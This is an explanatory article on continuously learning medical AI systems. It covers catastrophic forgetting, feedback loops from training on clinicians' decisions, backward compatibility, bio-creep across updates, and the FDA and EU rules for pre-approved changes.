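A false sepsis alert is seldom so obvious. The score might be high because of a long-standing kidney problem or a recent operation, and the nurse can find that out only by reading the record and examining the patient. In a few seconds, the nurse can judge little more than whether the alert seems plausible, and will accept a false alert that does. Time pressure may also make people rely more on the software, as it did with the pathologists who estimated tumour cells.

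When the software misses a polyp or a stroke, it marks nothing for the reviewer to check. To find the miss, someone has to search the whole colon or read the whole scan, which is the work they would have done without the software. Even a careful reviewer can't catch some errors at the time. If an alert warns of sepsis six hours ahead and the patient looks well, the nurse may not be able to tell whether it is false until the blood tests come back or the patient gets worse.

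## What changes when the system keeps learning?

What hospital staff learn about a locked model's errors this month should still hold next month, provided the patients, equipment and local practice stay the same. Staff can't rely on this with a continuously learning system, because its errors can change from one case to the next.

Makers still have a good reason to let a system learn, because drift can make a locked model less accurate. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives some ordinary causes. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts arrive in a new format. A celebrity may fall ill with a rare disease, leading many people who would never have seen a doctor to ask for a test. Learning from new cases looks like the natural remedy, because they come from the patients the system now has to judge.

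### One update, step by step

A continuously learning network changes its parameters by the same rule that set them during training:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta E(\theta_t; x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters just before case $t$, $x_t$ is the data on that case, such as an ultrasound frame, and $y_t$ is the answer on record, 1 for a cancer and 0 for a benign nodule. As before, $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta E$ lists how fast the error would grow if each parameter increased. Many systems would use a small batch of recent cases instead of one, but the formula is otherwise the same.

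The formula has no term for any earlier patient. It reduces the error on the latest case, whatever that does to the others. If $s(x')$ is the network's score for some other patient $x'$, one small update changes it by about

$$\Delta s(x') \approx -\eta \, \nabla_\theta s(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta E(\theta_t; x_t, y_t)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result is zero only if the two cases depend on different parameters or the products cancel. Cases in an imaging network depend on mostly the same parameters, so nearly every update changes nearly every score slightly.

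A made-up network with two weights, 0.5 for calcium specks and −0.3 for fluid, shows how this can go wrong. It adds the weights of the features present, converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic function, and flags anything above 0.50. A cancer with both features has a sum of 0.2 and a score of 0.55, so the network correctly flags it.

The next patient has a benign nodule with calcium and no fluid. The network gives it a score of 0.62, a false alarm, which the endocrinologist dismisses. With the usual measure of error, the gradient for the calcium weight is the score minus the correct answer of 0, or 0.62. If the step size is 0.5, the weight drops by 0.31 to 0.19. The benign nodule's score falls to 0.55, which is still a false alarm. But a cancer like the earlier one would now score 0.47, and the network would classify it as benign.

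The endocrinologist was right to dismiss the false alarm, but learning from that correction made the network worse at detecting the cancer. Step sizes in practice are usually far smaller than in this example, so a single case would seldom do this, though many similar cases in a row could.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call a sharp loss of earlier abilities during new learning catastrophic forgetting. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, measured it in language models. They trained a model on ten sets of biomedical text, one after another, with tasks such as answering research questions and spotting interactions between drugs. After each stage they tested the model on everything it had learned so far. They repeated this for eight different orders of the tasks and several ways of protecting old knowledge:

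| Training method | Average accuracy after all ten tasks | Average change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| New task only, no protection | 19–36% | −58 to −32 |
| Mixing in stored examples from old tasks | 58–64% | −16 to −5 |
| Also blocking steps that raise the error on stored examples | 67–74% | −7 to −1 |
| A separate set of added parameters for each task | 72–73% | not reported |
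| All ten tasks together | 75–77% | does not apply |

The unprotected model's final accuracy ranged from 19% to 36% depending only on the order of the tasks. Two hospitals that started with the same system and saw the same kinds of patients in a different order could therefore end up with systems of different quality.

The benchmark is a harder test than most clinics would be, because its tasks differ greatly from each other, whereas next week's thyroid patients will mostly resemble this week's. Forgetting can still occur within a single diagnostic task. In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) found it when they trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on CT scans from one hospital after another. They reduced it by storing and reusing scans from the patients whose internal representation in the network had shifted most.

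Stored cases help because each update then tries to reduce the error on earlier patients as well as new ones. But a hospital may not be free to use them. Zeng and colleagues point out that privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling patient records, so a maker may have to send the model from hospital to hospital and leave the data behind. The method in the table that uses separate parameters avoids this problem, but it requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins, and a stream of patients doesn't mark those boundaries.

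A maker could also let only part of the network learn. Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, tried this with networks that outline structures in gynaecological images. When they confined learning mostly to the narrow middle section, the networks kept their old abilities but learned little of the new task. Letting more of each network change improved learning of the new task but caused much more forgetting of the old one. Using different step sizes for different parts reduced the forgetting substantially, so the trade-off isn't fixed, but a maker still has to decide how much accuracy on the old task to risk for accuracy on the new one.

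### What does an approval prove?

If a clinician correctly approves 1,000 outputs from a locked model, those results give a fair estimate of its accuracy on similar patients because they all come from the same formula. If the system updates after every case, each result comes from a slightly different formula, and the next patient's output comes from a version that nobody has examined.

Kurd and Kelly addressed this problem in their safety criteria for neural networks, one of which is that a network's observable behaviour must stay predictable and repeatable while it learns. They defined observable behaviour as which output follows from which input, regardless of what happens to the weights, and repeatable as meaning that no previously valid output may become flawed. The two-weight network violates this criterion at its first update. Kurd and Kelly suggested finding constraints on learning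 through hazard analysis, the engineering practice of listing ways a system could cause harm, but they didn't demonstrate a network that met the criterion.

Software engineers reached a similar view from their own methods. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, argued that traditional testing and proof cannot certify systems that learn in use, because both rest on assumptions that no longer hold. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, set out those assumptions by writing every verification result in one form, roughly

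$$P(S \text{ meets } R \mid A) = p$$

In a test of a diagnostic network, $S$ is the network, $R$ might be a sensitivity of at least 90%, $A$ is the assumption that the test patients represent the patients it will be used on, and $p$ is how certain the result is. Sheldon and Mili considered $A$ doubtful for most software. If the network keeps learning, $S$ also changes. Last month's test result is still true of the network that was tested, but the hospital no longer uses that network.

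Proving that a learning network has a given property is difficult for the same reason. Its behavior next month depends partly on patients who haven't arrived yet, so an analyst would have to prove the property for every sequence of cases the network might receive.

Sheldon and Mili hoped engineers could combine several partial results, including proofs that a system keeps a minimal safety property even when its output is wrong. For a diagnostic network, that property might be a fixed rule against clearing a patient whose scan is missing. If the rule sits outside the part that learns, an engineer needs to check it only once. The rule wouldn't catch a wrong score on a good scan, which is the error the endocrinologist worries about.

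### How long before anyone notices a decline?

A hospital could monitor the system's results instead of seeking proof, but ill patients may be rare, and each one adds only a little evidence.

Suppose a network's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, so that it misses twice as many ill patients. The hospital wants a test with at most a 5% chance of raising the alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it's real (80% power). With $p_0 = 0.9$ and $p_1 = 0.8$, the number of patients with confirmed disease it needs is

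$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If 0.5% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to see about 13,800 patients to collect 69 cases. At 100 patients a day, that takes 138 days. A system that updates every week will have changed about 20 times by then.

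The wait depends heavily on how large the fall is and how common the disease is:

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Days at 0.5% prevalence | Days at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 138 | 14 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 506 | 51 |

In a thyroid clinic where 5% of nodules are malignant, weekly updates are slightly too frequent for the hospital to detect a fall to 80% between one version and the next few. In a screening programme, they are far too frequent.

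These figures assume that the hospital knows at once who has the disease. It usually doesn't, and the wait is longest for the patients who matter most here, those whom the network wrongly clears. They may have no biopsy, and their cancer may be found only a year later. If the hospital waits a year for each reference diagnosis, it completes the test on day 503, after about 72 weekly updates.

The 69 cases also come from different versions. In a screening programme with 100 patients a day, each weekly version processes only three or four cases of the disease. If the first ten versions had a sensitivity of 90% and the last ten had 80%, the average would be 85%, and the test would detect a problem only about 41% of the time. Even with a clear result, the hospital wouldn't know which update caused the problem or whether a later one had already fixed it.

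False alarms are much easier to monitor because healthy patients are plentiful. By the same formula, the hospital could detect a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% with about 150 healthy patients, or less than two days' work, once it knew they were healthy. An update that reduced false alarms but missed more cancers could therefore look like an improvement for months.

A maker can check each new version more quickly by running it on a stored set of cases with known diagnoses. This is a proper test, but only for patients like the stored ones. Because the system is updated to keep up with drift, its current patients may differ from those in the set.

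Clinical trials have the same problem over a longer period. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, notes that a randomised trial typically takes a year or more, and the model being tested may be out of date before the trial ends. The correct answers can change as well. When international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, some patients who had counted as cases no longer did. Such a change could lower a model's measured accuracy even if the model were locked.

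### Learning from its own advice

The update formula treats $y_t$, the recorded answer, as correct. In a busy hospital, the easiest answer to record is the clinician's final decision. The network's recommendation has already influenced that decision, which creates what researchers call a feedback loop.

In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, the network flagged 90 of 100 ill patients and missed 10. Suppose clinicians accept all 90 correct flags and catch 3 of the 10 misses. The hospital's records then contain 93 ill patients, and the network flagged 90 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. If the clinicians had caught 8 misses, it would appear to be 92%. If they had caught none, it would appear to be perfect. In general, with $R$ correct flags, $M$ misses and a share $c$ of the misses caught, the apparent sensitivity is

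$$\frac{R}{R + cM}$$

The network appears to perform better when clinicians check its results less carefully. The 7 missed patients also enter the training data labeled as healthy, and each update that uses them lowers the scores of similar patients further. Automation bias would speed this up.

Biopsies reveal only some of the network's mistakes. Doctors usually biopsy flagged nodules but not cleared ones, so the network learns when a flag was wrong but seldom learns about its misses. A system that learned from these records would probably start clearing more patients, although this is an inference from how hospitals collect these results and would need testing.

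Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that updates can amplify a model's errors unless someone takes steps to prevent it. Outside medicine, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data shaped by its own outputs can make it both more useful and more biased. The experiments included image classification and language tasks. The feedback loop was more stable when a model gave each answer about as often as it was the correct one.

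That kind of stability would make a diagnostic network less accurate. Imagine 100 nodules that look alike to the network, of which 20 are malignant. A network that calls all of them benign is right 80 times, but if clinicians accept its answers, its training data will contain 100 benign nodules and no cancers. A network that calls a random 20 of them malignant keeps the correct proportion of cancers in its training data, but it is right only about 68 times.

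#### When treatment removes the outcome

Feedback can also happen when everybody does their job well. For example, a network predicts that a patient will die, doctors treat the patient early, and the patient lives. The record links a dangerous pattern of results to a good outcome, and the next version learns to underestimate the danger.

Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern would die under ordinary care, and the network alerts doctors when the risk is above 35%. It correctly estimates 40% and raises alerts, and the extra treatment saves 10 patients, so only 30 die. A new version trained only on these records estimates 30% and raises no alerts, so 40 die. The next version, trained on the records of those deaths, estimates 40% and raises alerts again. If this cycle continues, every second version will fail to raise alerts for these patients, even though each version fits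 its training records perfectly.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) described the general problem that when clinicians change their decisions because of a model, they change how often the outcome occurs in future data. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed that an existing score can make its replacement miscalibrated, meaning that the new predicted risks no longer match the real ones. The old score prompts treatment that lowers the patient's risk, and an update that ignores this effect attributes the lower risk to the patient's own characteristics.

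The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. They simulated the use of prediction models on records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. To test retraining, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated doctors using it in the next. They changed the record from death to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if treatment had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

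The preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) reports that the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, in relative terms, after one retraining, with the threshold set to keep sensitivity at 90%. In the worst case, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 for every 100 patients who would have survived anyway. This happened when treatment prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

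That is a surprisingly large effect for so few altered records, and two details of the preprint may help explain it. First, the simulation assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly cleared came to harm because staff neglected them. Those patients looked healthy but had a bad outcome on record, and a model has to lower its threshold a long way to catch such cases. Second, sensitivity and specificity swung widely from one period to the next, so the result of a single retraining is partly luck. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at the 5% rate, and to 0.41 when treatment prevented half of the predicted deaths.

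Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data another model relies on. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing some of the kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, and a mortality model trained afterwards had 8% to 15% lower specificity. When the two models ran side by side, each made the other up to 28% less accurate, because treatment prompted by one changed the patient's condition after the other had made its prediction.

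Giving the new model data on which patients had received treatment because of a prediction helped, as did leaving those patients out, but neither correction fully restored specificity. Both require the hospital to record which predictions its staff acted on, and many hospitals don't.

Newer evidence from a system in use is less alarming. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome, and then modelled the effects of retraining. When they assumed that about 10% of alerts did so, the closest match to what they observed, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added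 up over repeated retrainings. Leaving patients who had an alert but no bad outcome out of the retraining data seemed to help.

Colacci and colleagues based their rate on real alerts, so their estimate is probably the better guide for a similar warning system, although it covers one hospital and they presented it as a conference poster. The accumulation of losses matters more than the size of any single loss. A system that retrains every week retrains about as many times in a year as an annually retrained system does in half a century.

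This second kind of loop mostly affects systems that predict the future, such as sepsis and mortality models. A thyroid cancer stays in the record as a cancer even after a surgeon removes it. Systems that read images are more exposed to clinicians' decisions becoming training labels.

### A better system and a worse team

An update that makes a system more accurate can still lead to worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust its predictions for those patients, even though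 they have become unreliable.

They tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a program named Marvin. A worker could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose a safe option that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, and take the safe option for those.

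Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new version made mistakes only on objects the old one had also got wrong, and their scores improved. For others, it also failed on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed. A worker who accepted all of Marvin's answers would have gained about a cent per object from either update, so the workers who lost out were those who had learned something about the old version.

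The workers' scores later recovered as they learned the new pattern, but the game gave them the right answer after every object. A clinician may wait weeks for a biopsy result, or never get one. The reviewer described earlier, who met an error about every 13 hours, would see only about three in a 40-hour week. If the system also updates every week, the reviewer has little chance of learning where it fails before its errors change. However, the workers had no expertise to fall back on, while an endocrinologist who examines every nodule independently depends much less on knowing where the program fails.

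To measure how much an update disturbs what users know, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A compatibility score of 1 means that no right answer has become wrong, which is essentially Kurd and Kelly's criterion of repeatability. Ordinary retraining scored much lower. A simple model that predicted deaths in hospital scored only 0.40, although its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. A small neural network scored 0.76 on the same task. The old versions had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, so a typical product update would presumably change less.

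A developer can improve compatibility by adding an extra training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. In the experiments, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy very little, though a strong one reduced it more. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) adapts the approach to clinical models that rank patients by risk. Frequent updates would still be a problem, because small losses accumulate. If each weekly update lost 1% of the original model's remaining correct answers and later updates never restored them, 59% would be left after a year.

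Clinicians may also have trouble understanding a change they do notice. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily better. If each hospital's copy of the system learns from its own patients, a doctor who works at two hospitals could get both diagnoses on the same day.

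Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning. Explaining the new output wouldn't solve the problem, because the doctor needs to know why it differs from the old one. Hatherley considers explanations that compare versions, regular reports on changes, and compatible updates, and finds serious limits in all of them.

### Language models that change between versions

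Most language-model products change when the maker replaces them with a newly trained version, not by learning from each patient. The hospital may have little say in when that happens, and for the clinician the effect can be much the same as with a system that keeps learning. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of cloud services for image recognition, where an update meant to improve the service can cause unexpected errors in other software that relies on it.

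Clinical studies have trouble keeping up with changes to models. The two trials of deliberately faulty ChatGPT advice described earlier used different versions of the model, but each tested physicians with only one version. Neither can therefore show what happens when physicians who have learned how one model behaves are given another. Bansal's game suggests that they might do worse for a while, but that is far from evidence about physicians.

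Zeng and colleagues warn of "silent regressions", in which an update improves a model's results on new data but damages abilities that were already validated. In their benchmark, performance fell most on assigning several overlapping topics to a research paper, while it held up fairly well on multiple-choice questions. A hospital that rechecked a new version only with multiple-choice medical questions could therefore miss much of the harm.

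Evidence about safe updating may not transfer between models either. Blocking update steps that raised the error on stored examples worked well on the benchmark's main model, where average accuracy ended at 69% in a shorter version of the experiment. On a small Qwen model, the same method ended at 38%, slightly below the 41% it reached without protection. A maker that switches to a new underlying model would have to test its updating method again.

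### How much does frequent updating gain?

The case for accepting these risks depends on how much accuracy a system loses without updates. Two simulations from 2026 give some idea of this loss in models that predict at triage which emergency patients will need hospital admission.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model retrained every week with one that never changed. The weekly model had a Brier score of 0.113 and the unchanged model 0.123. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models differed more clearly in calibration, because the unchanged model's probabilities had drifted further from the real admission rates.

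In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years without retraining. It did worst between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. Retraining raised the average to about 0.89.

These gains are real but modest, and admission is an easy outcome to learn from because the hospital knows within hours whether a patient was admitted. A cancer-screening system would have to wait much longer for reliable answers, so weekly updates would mostly use incomplete ones. Two models are too few to show how often diagnostic networks in general need retraining, and *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2026 perspective on eye care, criticizes academic medicine for having no systematic way to study the question.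 In the six-year simulation, though, retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six (0.892 against 0.893), so the developers could have spent months testing each version without losing accuracy.

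## Can the learning be held back and checked in batches?

In the six-year simulation of hospital admissions, retraining twice a year worked as well as retraining four times a year. A maker that wants its network to learn can therefore often wait between updates. It can lock the version that clinicians use, train a copy on new cases in the background, and release the copy only after it passes a series of tests. The maker then locks that copy until the next one replaces it.

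Updating in batches keeps the network the same for long enough to measure its performance, though it doesn't make the network easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a hospital needed 138 days to collect enough cases to detect a fall in sensitivity, and weekly updates spread those cases over about 20 versions. With updates every six months, they all come from one version. The wait for reference diagnoses is still a problem. If each takes a year, the hospital will be using its third version by the time it has the results for the first.

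### What can an expert review at each step?

The maker starts by collecting new cases and their reference diagnoses, some for training and some for testing. An expert can check whether these patients resemble those the network will be used on, and whether the diagnoses are right. Checking the diagnoses can interrupt the feedback loop described earlier. A continuously learning system could train on a missed cancer as a healthy case the same day, while a maker that works in batches has time to wait for follow-up or ask a panel to read the case again.

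A clinician can review little during retraining, because the result is millions of changed weights. An engineer can review how retraining is set up, including which parts of the network may change, whether old cases are included to limit forgetting, and what triggers retraining.

Next, the maker runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases, which neither version saw in training. A clinician can review the cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, as well as the overall scores. Ten newly missed cancers of the same rare type would be more worrying than ten unrelated misses.

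A stored test set becomes less reliable as the maker reuses it to choose between versions. Suppose it contains 400 cancers and the current version's true sensitivity is 90%. Chance alone typically moves the measured sensitivity by about 1.5 percentage points. If the maker tries 20 new versions whose true sensitivity is also 90%, the best of them will score about 92.8% on average, assuming their errors are independent. Real versions share many of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but a maker that keeps choosing the top scorer on the same cases will still overestimate its progress.

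#### Shadow running

A version that passes can then go into shadow running, in which it processes live cases without showing its output to those who treat the patient. This can reveal problems that stored cases don't, such as a scanner setting that the hospital changed last month. It also makes efficient use of an expert's time. If both versions either flag or clear each of $N$ patients, the difference in their accuracy is

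$$\frac{b - c}{N}$$

where $b$ is the number of patients whom only the new version got right and $c$ the number whom only the old one got right. Patients on whom the two versions agree don't affect the difference. If they disagree on 150 of 10,000 patients, an expert who takes 3 minutes per case can review the disagreements in 7.5 hours, instead of spending 500 hours on everyone.

The expert should count cancers separately. If the new version is right in 90 of the 150 disagreements and the old one in 60, the new version makes 30 fewer errors. But if the old version detected 8 cancers among those 150 cases and the new one only 3, the hospital would miss 5 more cancers after the switch.

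It can be difficult to find out which version was right when they disagree. The endocrinologist may order a biopsy when the old version flags a nodule, but nothing happens when only the hidden new version flags it, so nobody finds out whether that flag was correct. An expert who reviews the disagreement and suspects cancer can't ethically keep quiet for the sake of the test, so the hospital needs a rule for telling the treating doctor. Each time the hospital uses that rule, the new version affects care before its release.

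Shadow running also can't show how people will respond to the output. The Boston-area study of Epic's sepsis model ran the model silently and could count the false alerts, but couldn't measure how many of them nurses would have ignored.

#### Limited release and return to the old version

The maker can first release the new version to one hospital or a few clinicians to see how people respond. Four weeks at 100 patients a day gives 2,800 patients, of whom 14 would have the disease at 0.5% prevalence. A network with 90% sensitivity would miss 1.4 of them on average, and one with 80% would miss 2.8, a difference too small to detect with so few cases. A short limited release therefore mainly tests false alarms, speed and working habits, and a good result is only weak evidence that the network rarely misses disease.

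If results get worse, the hospital can return to the old version, as long as the maker has kept it and it still works with the hospital's equipment. It helps to decide beforehand what result would trigger a return, because people who have spent months on an update may be slow to call it a failure. After the return, the hospital can run the old version on the scans of patients whom the withdrawn version cleared, but someone then has to decide which of them to call back.

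### Bio-creep

A network can decline over many updates even if each one passes a careful test. Suppose each new version may be up to 1 percentage point less sensitive than the one it replaces. Some allowance of this kind is hard to avoid, because no test can show that two versions are exactly equal. An update that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 89% passes, and so does the next, from 89% to 88%. After ten such updates, sensitivity is 80% and the network misses twice as many ill patients as it did at the start.

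With an allowance of $\delta$ per update, all the tests together guarantee only that after $k$ updates

$$s_k \ge s_0 - k\delta$$

where $s_0$ is the original sensitivity. Drug researchers know this problem from trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved, and they call it bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in medical software, where the risk is greater because a maker can change software far more often than a drug.

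Even a well-meaning maker might accept a small loss with each change to get a simpler model or one that needs fewer measurements. But Feng and colleagues also note that companies have used pointless changes to sell a supposedly improved product, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.

In their simulations, a new version was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 5 points below the reference version's and at least one of them was higher. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each version looked like a reasonable trade-off, but any two in a row lowered both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 points.

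The outcome depended on which earlier version the new one had to match. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each simulation:

| How the proposed versions changed | Never update | Compare with the version in use | Compare with the original | Compare with every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly got worse | 78.8% | 71.5% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Improved, then alternately worsened and improved | 69.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 79.9% |
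| Learned from a growing set of patients | 57.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Comparing only with the version in use allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented it, but in the second simulation this rule gave away much of the earlier improvement, since a version could get worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version did well in all three. (The third row makes updating look better than it usually would, because the original model had learned from only 20 patients.)

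The policy in the last column also limits errors from repeated testing. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, and the maker submits 20 bad updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the maker a budget. Each proposal used part of it, which made the tests stricter, and the maker got that part back only after a set period. This kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any stretch of 15 rounds.

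#### What strict testing costs

Strict comparisons need a lot of patients. Suppose the old and new versions have the same true sensitivity but disagree on a share $d$ of cancers. With the same 5% and 80% as in the earlier calculation, the number of confirmed cancers a maker needs to show that the new version is no more than $\delta$ worse is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, d}{\delta^2}$$

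If the two versions disagree on 4% of cancers and the allowed loss of sensitivity is 1 point, the comparison needs about 2,470 cancers. The hospital in the example sees one every two days, so it would need more than 13 years. Allowing a loss of 2 points reduces the number to about 620, but ten updates could then lower sensitivity by 20 points if the maker compared each version only with the previous one.

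In practice the maker has to pool cases from many hospitals and replace old cases as patients and equipment change. A score of 90% on the new set may not mean the same as 90% on the old one, because the new cases may be harder. The maker can solve this by running every earlier version of the network on the new set, which is a good reason to keep them all.

A maker could also limit the total loss, for example by withdrawing any version more than 2 points below the best one so far. This has much the same effect as comparing each new version with every approved one, and is easier to explain to a hospital.

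### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has let it get planned changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August of that year according to the National Law Review. It isn't binding. It calls for the same three parts as the earlier edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which set them out as follows:

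- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, says how often the maker expects to make them, and states whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will install updates and tell users about them. If a version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and not release the version.
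- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

In the 2024 edition, the FDA also asks many of the questions an expert reviewer would ask, such as how many clinicians decided the reference diagnoses, what stops the maker from learning too much about a test set it reuses, and whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version. Users should learn from the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance.

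#### A worked example

The FDA illustrates the process with hypothetical devices, including an intensive care program that reads signals such as the electrocardiogram and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, but suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the plan allows it to fall by up to 2 percentage points.

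The maker collects data and retrains the model according to the protocol. In testing, false alarms fall significantly, and the maker can show that sensitivity is no more than 2 points below the original device's. The maker may then update the labelling, inform users and release the new version without asking the FDA again.

If the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it must submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another FDA example, about ventilator settings, the plan included the change, but the maker had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it also had to apply again.

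#### Who checks the later versions?

Experts at the FDA review the plan once, before the first update. After that, the maker runs the tests and decides whether its own versions have passed. If the maker later applies for a change outside the plan, the FDA wants a summary of what has changed but doesn't intend to reassess whether the earlier updates were adequate. The arrangement relies heavily on a good protocol and on the maker following it. Departing from the plan can be illegal, which gives the maker a reason to be careful.

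In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This prevents the fall from 90% to 80%, but it doesn't protect all later gains. Suppose early updates raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%, after which each version loses 1 point. If the allowance is 1 point and the tests measure perfectly, the results differ by rule:

| Each new version must match, within 1 point | Lowest sensitivity that can still pass |
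|---|---|
| The last version | No limit |
| The original | 89% |
| The original and the last version | 89%, after six updates |
| Every approved version | 94% |

The FDA's two comparisons slow the decline but allow sensitivity to fall to 89%. A plan could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best one so far, which the guidance does not prohibit.

Quality could similarly decline from one product to the next. Most AI devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If each new product could match a slightly worse predecessor, quality could gradually decline across the market. The law partly prevents this by requiring a new product to match the predecessor as it was before any changes under its plan. But once the FDA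 has cleared the changed device in a later application, new products can be compared with that version too.

Hospitals can't assume that anyone outside the maker is measuring how updated devices perform. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure their performance in ordinary use.

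### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

The FDA's rules could allow a continuously learning system. In December 2024, the agency said it would consider plans that include automatic updates, which software installs without human review. It called this an evolving area that adds complexity, and suggested that makers set limits on what these updates may change.

It is less clear whether the agency has authorised a diagnostic device that works this way. In 2019, Feng and colleagues wrote that the agency had only ever approved locked algorithms. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, which doesn't say whether any of them learn continuously in use. A hospital that wants to know whether a product's parameters can change between releases should ask the maker, because an "AI-enabled" label doesn't show this.

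### Changes agreed in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats planned changes similarly. Under Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the maker had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

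Article 15(4) requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. A maker could describe its updates perfectly in advance and still break this rule, for instance by training the network on clinicians' decisions that the network had influenced, without correcting for that influence.

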